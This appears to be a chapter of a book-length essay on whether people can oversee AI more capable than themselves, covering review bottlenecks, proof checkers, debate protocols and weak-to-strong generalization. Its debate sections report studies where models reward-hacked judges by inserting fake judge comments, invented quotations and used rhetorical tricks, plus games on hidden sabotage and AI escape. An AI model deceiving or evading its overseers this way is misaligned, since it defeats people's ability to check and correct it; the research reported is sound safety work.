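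The AI in these experiments was far weaker than today's, but later trials with language models also give little sign that people working with AI do better than AI alone. In a trial published in October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the team's 2025 trial on how to treat patients after diagnosis, GPT-4 helped doctors, but those who used it did no better than GPT-4 alone.

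Relying on AI may also erode the skills that overseers need. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

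The experiments on combinations measured the quality of the final answers, but an overseer doesn't have to supply a better answer, so people can remain useful as overseers after they have stopped improving the AI's answers. The reviewer in the example could put doubtful cases on hold instead of changing them. With the better AI, she would hold 68 cases, 30 of them real errors, and only 20 errors would get past her instead of 50. The other 38 cases would be delayed needlessly, which is well worth accepting if the errors could kill someone but a nuisance if they are spelling mistakes.

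But this assumes she still recognises 60% of the errors. She would really have fallen behind if the work became so hard that she recognised only 10%, because she would then stop five errors and miss 45, with the same 38 delays.

### Too fast to interrupt

A chief executive can't follow everything in a large company, but she can understand the main decisions. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a book-length case against building AGI, describes a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. In a week, her staff would do about two years' work. Even if they were no cleverer than she is, she would fall behind. She could understand any decision she had time to study, but by then they would have acted on it and on hundreds of others that followed from it.

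Software outpaced its overseers at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. On 1 August the firm began using new share-trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders because it could not detect that it had already filled them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

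The program was easy to understand. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made the losses worse, because those servers then began to malfunction in the same way. People who have to correct a fast system before they understand what is wrong can easily guess wrong.

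When a system acts too fast for people to stop it, the usual solution is to have another machine stop it. A modern household fuse box contains a device that compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back, and cuts the power within a fraction of a second if some is leaking, perhaps through a person. Nobody has to react in time, because engineers decided in advance how much leakage was too much. Knight could have set a similar limit on the total value of its trades, and the SEC faulted it for lacking adequate controls of this kind. But this works only for dangers that somebody can define in advance and a machine can measure, and it is much harder to define a limit on misleading a patient than a limit on trades.

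Another answer is to require a person's approval before the system acts, but people get tired of approving things. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such safety alerts. Many of the alerts were unimportant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. Keep The Future Human expects the same to happen to executives and military commanders. As an AI system's advice repeatedly proves good, the human's role could shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

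The chapter goes further and compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" wouldn't apply. The chapter supports this with the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby published in 1956. In the chapter's rough paraphrase, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary.

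Ashby's law concerns the disturbances that a controller has to counteract to keep the result acceptable, so a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat with two settings can keep a living room comfortable even though the air contains about 10^27 molecules, all moving differently. If three kinds of disturbance each need a different response, a controller with two responses can't deal with them all, but one response is enough for a thousand kinds if it works for every one. Switching a system off is such a response, as long as the switch works and people can do without the system for a while. This option gives human overseers an advantage, but they lose much of it if they come to depend on a system so heavily that they can't do without it.

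### Too plentiful to review

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an internal model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates at between $100 and $1,000.

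OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, 2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

About 45% of the papers came with some code in the proof-checking language Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% had a complete formal proof. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code.

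Machine checking greatly reduces how much people have to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take about nine years of full-time work to read at five seconds a line. But a person still has to make sure the computer checked the right statement. According to Xena's post, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, but OpenAI had never said it did. Five weeks after the release, nobody had made the necessary checks systematically, though the post gives no reason to expect the theorems to fail them.

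Mathematicians' first reactions mixed admiration with helplessness. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton named three problems on the list that he cared a lot about and said there were at least ten others. He expected that going through all those proofs would take months, and from a quick look, the quality of the writing seemed to vary wildly. Henry Bradford wrote that events had moved so far ahead of mathematicians that they couldn't know how to respond. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put the paper "straight into the bin".

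Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton were already worried about computer-checked proofs in 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that theorems become accepted through a social process in which people read, criticise, generalise and use them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and predict that human attention will be too limited to keep up with separating signal from noise. "Noise" is a poor description of computer-checked results, because the proofs are correct even if they are unpleasant to read, but the point about attention is stronger. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is much more positive about the results, but he also thinks their eventual usefulness depends on somebody understanding the new ideas, unless people leave that to AI as well.

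Mathematicians as a whole can manage one release of this size. If each of the 372 results took a specialist two weeks to check, the work would total about 15 years, but hundreds of specialists could finish it in a month. The burden was heaviest in fields such as group theory, where a few people had to read results on many of their main problems at once. Releases like this every month would be much harder to manage. If running costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, such a result would cost between 10 cents and a dollar to produce in five years, but the mathematician's time needed to check it will not get cheaper in the same way.

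### Who reads the code

Software companies face this problem every day. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

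A 2006 study of code review at Cisco, published by the software company SmartBear, found that reviewers missed many more defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, reviewing 100 lines takes 12 minutes, and reviewing 4,500 lines takes nine hours. If an engineer's daily output grew 45-fold, from 100 lines to 4,500, a colleague who read every line could need a whole working day to check it.

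Much of the available evidence suggests that people aren't keeping up with checking AI's work. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, examined records from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more sets of code changes and took 91% longer to review each set.

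Anthropic found a similar bottleneck in its own work. When it introduced an AI code reviewer in March 2026, it said the share of proposed changes receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Some of the earlier changes may have needed no comment, and Anthropic was advertising a product. Still, the increase suggests that human reviewers had been skimming many changes that contained something worth mentioning. None of these figures measures how many serious faults remained after review, which an overseer would most want to know.

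Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about six months to review that much code. But reviewers don't always need to read every line. A translation is easier to test than a new program because the old version shows what the new one should do.

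### AI reviewers and samples

Overseers can use AI too, and it should speed up their work for the same reasons it speeds up everyone else's. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for explicit counterexamples to the main theorems of recent mathematics papers. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and human readers had presumably missed some of those errors. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate was 1.5%, or two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate.

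The fall in reported errors in the study's later period could mean that the papers contained fewer errors or that more errors went undetected. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger, who took part in the study, thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected the errors it found. That would be very good news for oversight. But he adds that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments written by AI, and over a quarter of papers in the later period acknowledged using AI.

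Planting known errors would help distinguish these explanations. If researchers put 50 mistakes into a set of AI-written papers and the checker found 40 of them, along with four mistakes that were already there, it probably missed about one more of the original mistakes. This estimate is reliable only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Formal proof has a similar difficulty, because AI can now produce formal mathematics much faster than experts can organize it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI's role but worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a badly done effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

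Overseers can also check a sample, as food inspectors and tax authorities do. If a reviewer picks 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the manuscripts are faulty, because a higher rate would probably have shown up in her sample. The sample size she needs depends on how low a fault rate she wants to establish, and hardly at all on the total. If she finds no faults in a random sample of 300, she can be just as confident that the rate is below about 1%, whether the system has produced ten thousand items or ten million.

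Checking a random sample makes the volume of work much less of a problem when individual faults are tolerable, but it doesn't help much when a single fault could be a disaster. If one change in 10,000 would let an intruder into a hospital's records, a reviewer who checks a random 5% of the changes has only a 5% chance of seeing it. If she knows in advance which parts of the program are most dangerous, she can do better by reading every change to the part that controls access and sampling the rest.

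### Waiting for review to catch up

If overseers can't check work fast enough, they can reduce the amount they receive. Curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. After a flood of worthless AI-written reports, its maintainers stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to give people less reason to send them. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) instead proposes organising the checking of AI-generated mathematics through a public site where mathematicians examine, correct and eventually validate the results.

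On 29 September 2026 an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models. Constantin reports that the group feared a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". It also wanted companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group could not impose a delay, and although OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, it posted the 722 manuscripts a week later. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI did offer money for workshops and conferences on AI-produced results.

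Competition makes it expensive for a company to wait voluntarily for a review. Suppose that skipping the review creates a 1% chance of a serious failure, which would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $10 billion. The review then saves the company $5 million on average and saves the world, including the company, $105 million. If waiting would cost the company $20 million in business lost to faster rivals, it will skip the review, even though the review saves the world about five times that amount. If every rival also had to wait, the company would lose fewer customers, and waiting might cost it only $3 million. It would then choose the review even if it cared only about itself.

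Keep The Future Human concludes that no competitor in such a race can stop alone, because each thinks it must continue as long as the others do. Companies that use AI face the same pressure. A company will find it hard to keep a person in the loop who takes an hour per decision when its rivals let AI decide in seconds. Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down while METR was measuring an acceleration inside his own company, which fits this account.

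The conclusion is too broad, because companies do sometimes wait to release a model. When OpenAI posted the manuscripts, it had not yet released the model that produced them, and said it was working to do so responsibly. But a developer can still use a model it hasn't released, and this one had already produced more mathematics than its readers could absorb.

Aviation shows how competition weakens review and how a regulator can restore it. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because airlines were ordering the rival Airbus A320neo. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees, and the agency's own staff did not fully understand new software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for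 20 months in the United States, while Airbus kept selling the A320neo.

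## Whether a weaker mind can check a stronger one

The main technical reply to step 4 of the argument against oversight is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. They remained unknown until Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, presented them to the American Mathematical Society. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Frank Nelson Cole gave his talk in silence. He worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand, getting 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. In 1911 he told a colleague that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays."

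Cole's three years of Sundays came to about 156 days spent finding the factors. Multiplying them together takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a patient schoolchild could do in an hour. The audience could check the result without trusting Cole or understanding how he had found the factors, so the check would also have worked if they had come from a swindler or a superintelligence.

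Many claims are harder to check than Cole's. An auditor can point to a suspicious payment, but has no single payment to point to when reporting that all of them are in order. Overseers mostly want to know that nothing is wrong, so they often need more than a quick look at the answer.

### Proof checkers

A computer can verify that a mathematical proof is correct. In the proof-checking language Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The only part of Lean that people need to trust is the kernel, which enforces these rules. It is only a few thousand lines long, so experts can examine it closely and write independent versions to compare with it. An AI system could find a proof by guesswork, or by ideas that no human understands, but the kernel would accept it only if every step followed the rules. People can therefore accept a proof that they could not have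 found or read themselves.

People who check a proof with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgot the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would have a very short proof, because no such n exists. Lean would be correct to accept that proof, but the proof wouldn't establish Fermat's theorem.

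A formula that looks right on the page can also mean something different in Lean, whose conventions surprise some newcomers. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 too. A careful reader checks the definitions behind the statement and has Lean list the axioms the proof relies on, in case one of them assumes the result. These checks take much less time than reading millions of lines of proof. But they need a person who knows what the theorem was supposed to say, and most work that people want to oversee has no formal statement. For example, nobody has written a definition of misleading medical advice that a kernel could check.

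### Checking by asking questions

A checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions than by reading an argument. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two pens that look the same to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

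Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the idea in the 1980s. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a fast checker that asks random questions can verify any claim in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Working out who would win a game with perfect play is often such a problem, if the number of moves has a reasonable limit.

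So no general law requires a checker to be as powerful as the system it checks. But Shamir's result applies to claims with an exact mathematical form, and answering the checker's questions may take more computing power than any real system has. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical treatment has no procedure like the coin toss that would reliably expose a false answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this situation resembles a setup called consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions. In experiments with human consultants who had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, the consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

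### Debate

A second expert who gains by exposing the first one's mistakes could reveal such evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

1. Two AI agents see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that made the most useful true statements.
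4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

One of their examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about Alaska and Bali, because the debate has narrowed the question to how long a passport takes.

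The same narrowing can settle questions the judge could never answer alone. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She then has to state how many are below 500 and how many are above. If her two figures add up to 169, at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes below 2^67, 67 splits would be enough, although the judge could never count them all.

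Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a debate before a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. They present this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no real AI plays perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, the judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript. In practice, debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

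"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test in which a program identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels. With six pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, but when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one. Debate needs some evidence of this kind, because a judge can't settle an argument about how a coin landed, for example, without seeing the coin.

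### Errors that neither debater can find

Even an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong may be unable to find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that this happened when they ran debates between people about physics problems. The dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest side couldn't find.

Cole's number shows how the trick works. In an 1890 debate about whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, the dishonest debater could argue that it has no factor below 100 million, and none between 100 million and its square root, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows from Lucas's result that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and nobody did until 1903. Barnes and Christiano make the same point with a 617-digit number. They don't think this example would fool a judge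 in practice, because the honest debater could explain why testing whether a number is prime is easier than factoring it. They couldn't find a similar explanation for the physics arguments.

The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim supports his answer, then defends it with another claim of the same kind. After many repetitions, some of his claims are probably false, but he can't reveal which because he doesn't know.

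A judge who checks a random sample of the steps would probably miss a single fatal error, just as a code reviewer would. An honest argument of the same length would look the same to her, and a dishonest debater could claim that it must contain an error somewhere. Checking each step carefully isn't enough either. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, she should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion.

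Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted for arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. A doctor may be right to feel 90% confident in a diagnosis because she has seen thousands of patients, but she might be unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check step by step.

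### Protocols against hidden errors

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a form of debate that an honest debater can always win without much more computation than the task requires. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge, so they can't hide an error in an unwritten step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system might solve a problem in a short computation that could become far too long to write when translated into steps a human can judge.

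In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep the argument short by changing the opponent's task. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. Bob no longer has to find the hidden error. If neither of them knows where it is, he can give Alice's claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

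One example is a large change to a computer program. Bob may not be able to find a bug, but he can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If Alice provides enough tests, the code is probably sound even if Bob has doubts about each test.

The method can't approve every correct argument. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. Changing each claim's probability by less than one percentage point can make the conclusion likely or unlikely, and no one can reliably judge such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An argument that needs only 60 of the 100 claims to be true would be stable. Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he will also defeat some true ones.

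That is the safer way to fail, but it excludes a lot of careful reasoning. A long chain of deductions is fragile in this way because one false step can ruin it. In mathematics, a proof checker can inspect every step, but history and law have no equivalent. An early version of the theory defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the six coauthors later found and fixed the mistake.

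### Early experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people difficult questions and an unreliable chat assistant. People who used the assistant did substantially better than it did alone, and better than they did without it. This showed that people could get useful help from a model without believing all of its answers.

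Many experiments on debate used questions about a long story that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debates, and weaker models were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

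Judges who can't see the story may benefit from debate mainly because the debaters quote it. A person overseeing a superintelligence might have the same documents it has and still not understand them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of gap in 2024 by having weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

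### Debate in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps judges who can see everything. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

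A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. If it is right, human overseers of a far more able AI should easily have a better critic, but they would also need to be able to check its objections.

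Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made sure about half the judges began with a mistaken belief. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference.

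This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance. A developer that replaced human judges with cheaper models could therefore lose the benefit.

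A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side tried to influence the judge with jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a repeated early impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and they could help either side, truthful or not.

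The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick would probably have less effect. But training could also select for effective tricks, because it rewards whatever wins. If both debaters learned the same tricks, some of the effects might cancel out, but the judge would then have to find the evidence among twice as much rhetoric.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when models train on a judge's verdicts. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in the grading instead of doing the task well. A model playing a role called Alice solved mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged the solutions. In the most important comparison, the model playing Alice also played Bob, who criticised each solution and gained whatever reward Alice lost.

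Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. About 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or Bob. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. With Bob, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and Alice's answers stayed near their best.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
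| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. Its steadiness matters more than this gain because, on a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when the model had started to get worse and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic, Bob, also hacked the judge. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to impose a limit. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will still lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They tested only mathematics, where errors are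 unusually easy to point out.

An adversarial format such as debate may be a poor choice for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened the stronger judges' results by about 3%. Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they aren't making the same mistake or cooperating against the judge.

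### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied an approach that doesn't require the weaker side to recognise every wrong answer. They asked whether a strong model could learn a task from a weak model's imperfect labels and outperform the weak model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. The setup stands in for a future in which humans provide the labels and a superhuman model learns from them.

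Suppose a weak model gets 60% of the questions on a test right, and a strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 72% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the two scores, or 60% of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, when trained by a model about as able as GPT-2, often performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

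A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows a lot. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the effect to the strong model's better internal representations. If the student has already learned to tell ducks from geese, it uses a thousand labelled photographs mainly to learn that the teacher wants this distinction. If the teacher mislabels a fifth of them at random, the mistakes form no pattern, so the student may learn the distinction and ignore the mistakes.

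But if the teacher calls every white duck a goose, the student can learn that rule too. People make many systematic mistakes, such as believing confident answers, and a very able student might become good at predicting what its teachers will believe instead of what is true. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by estimating, before training begins, which of the weak teacher's labels deserve trust. That helps if the bad labels are recognisable, but nobody has a separate set of correct answers for questions that are beyond every human.

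### When the gap widens

The experiments in 2026 mostly tested one judge against a somewhat stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 400 points means voters would prefer the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time.

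They also considered chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller steps are each safer, but the chain needs more of them, and every one has to succeed. The estimates below use the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
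| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's success rate was much higher than the other games', but barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap widened, with debate levelling off near 50%.

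Which side gained more from greater ability depended on the game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors, though mainly because more capable saboteurs more often produced sabotage that worked, rather than because they hid it better. Developers could therefore look for forms of oversight in which extra intelligence soon stops helping the deceiver, just as it soon stops helping a player in tic-tac-toe.

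These percentages are not the chance of controlling a real superintelligence. The models played the villain only because they were told to, the overseers had few tools, and the estimates assume that trends among models available by early 2025 would continue in a straight line. The trend is still worrying because oversight has to work repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure meant permanent loss of control, even a small risk would accumulate. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control would fall to about half after 69 rounds.

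### Work with no cheap check

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether raising the retirement age will leave the country better off in 2060. Officials can check the arithmetic, look up the sources and test whether the system's method would have predicted the effects of earlier reforms. But the answer also depends on birth rates, migration, technology and how people respond over three decades. The government will have acted on the advice long before anyone can compare the prediction with the result.

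Even in 2060 the comparison would be incomplete, because nobody could observe what would have happened under the old retirement age. People would also disagree about what "better off" means, perhaps because some had gained at others' expense. A debate could expose a false statistic or an omitted group of workers, but it couldn't reduce the whole question to one fact that a judge could look up. The argument would also depend on many uncertain claims at once, and an error that nobody can find does the most damage in arguments of that kind.

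Open-ended research has some of these difficulties, as do summaries of documents too long for the judge to read. Kenton and colleagues name both, along with judgements about competing values, as tasks that most need this kind of oversight, and warn that a persuasive but false argument may be much harder to recognise there than in mathematics. Overseers can still choose policies that are easier to check, for instance by trying a reform in a few regions first or asking for predictions that can be tested within a year. This doesn't work for a decision that has to be made once and can't be reversed.

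### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers have argued that mathematics makes control impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this argument on Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would hurt people. If such a test existed, it could also determine whether any program P ever stops. A new program could run P sealed off from the world, then do something harmful if P stops. The new program would be harmful exactly when P stops, so testing it for harm would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

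Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any trait that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the trait and others don't. For example, no test can determine for every program whether it will ever print the word "fire".

But a programmer can easily write a program that never prints "fire" by adding a filter that removes the word from everything the program is about to print. The theorem rules out a single test that gives the right answer for all programs, including those designed to defeat it. People can still build a particular program in a way that lets them prove what it will do.

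Engineers already write some software so that they can prove it correct. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The seL4 code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof was about 200,000. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying the behavior of every program, whether an operating system or an AI, but the researchers had written this one with the proof in mind.

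Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are undecidable. Some traits of a program are outside the theorem's scope, such as whether it stops within a million steps on a given input, which anyone can check by running it for that many steps. Fox also notes that certainty about an intelligent system would require a formal proof, a very high bar, but that such proofs may be possible for particular systems and requirements.

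A practical test could also answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It would never have to be wrong, because it could answer "unknown" whenever it failed to find a proof, and overseers could refuse to run anything it hadn't found safe. But it might answer "unknown" for every useful AI system. Nobody has a formal definition of harm, and training adjusts a large neural network's billions of parameters without regard for making a proof possible. Overseers who insisted on a proof would have to accept systems that are simpler, more restricted and probably less able than the ones their competitors were using.

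## Governing something more capable than oneself

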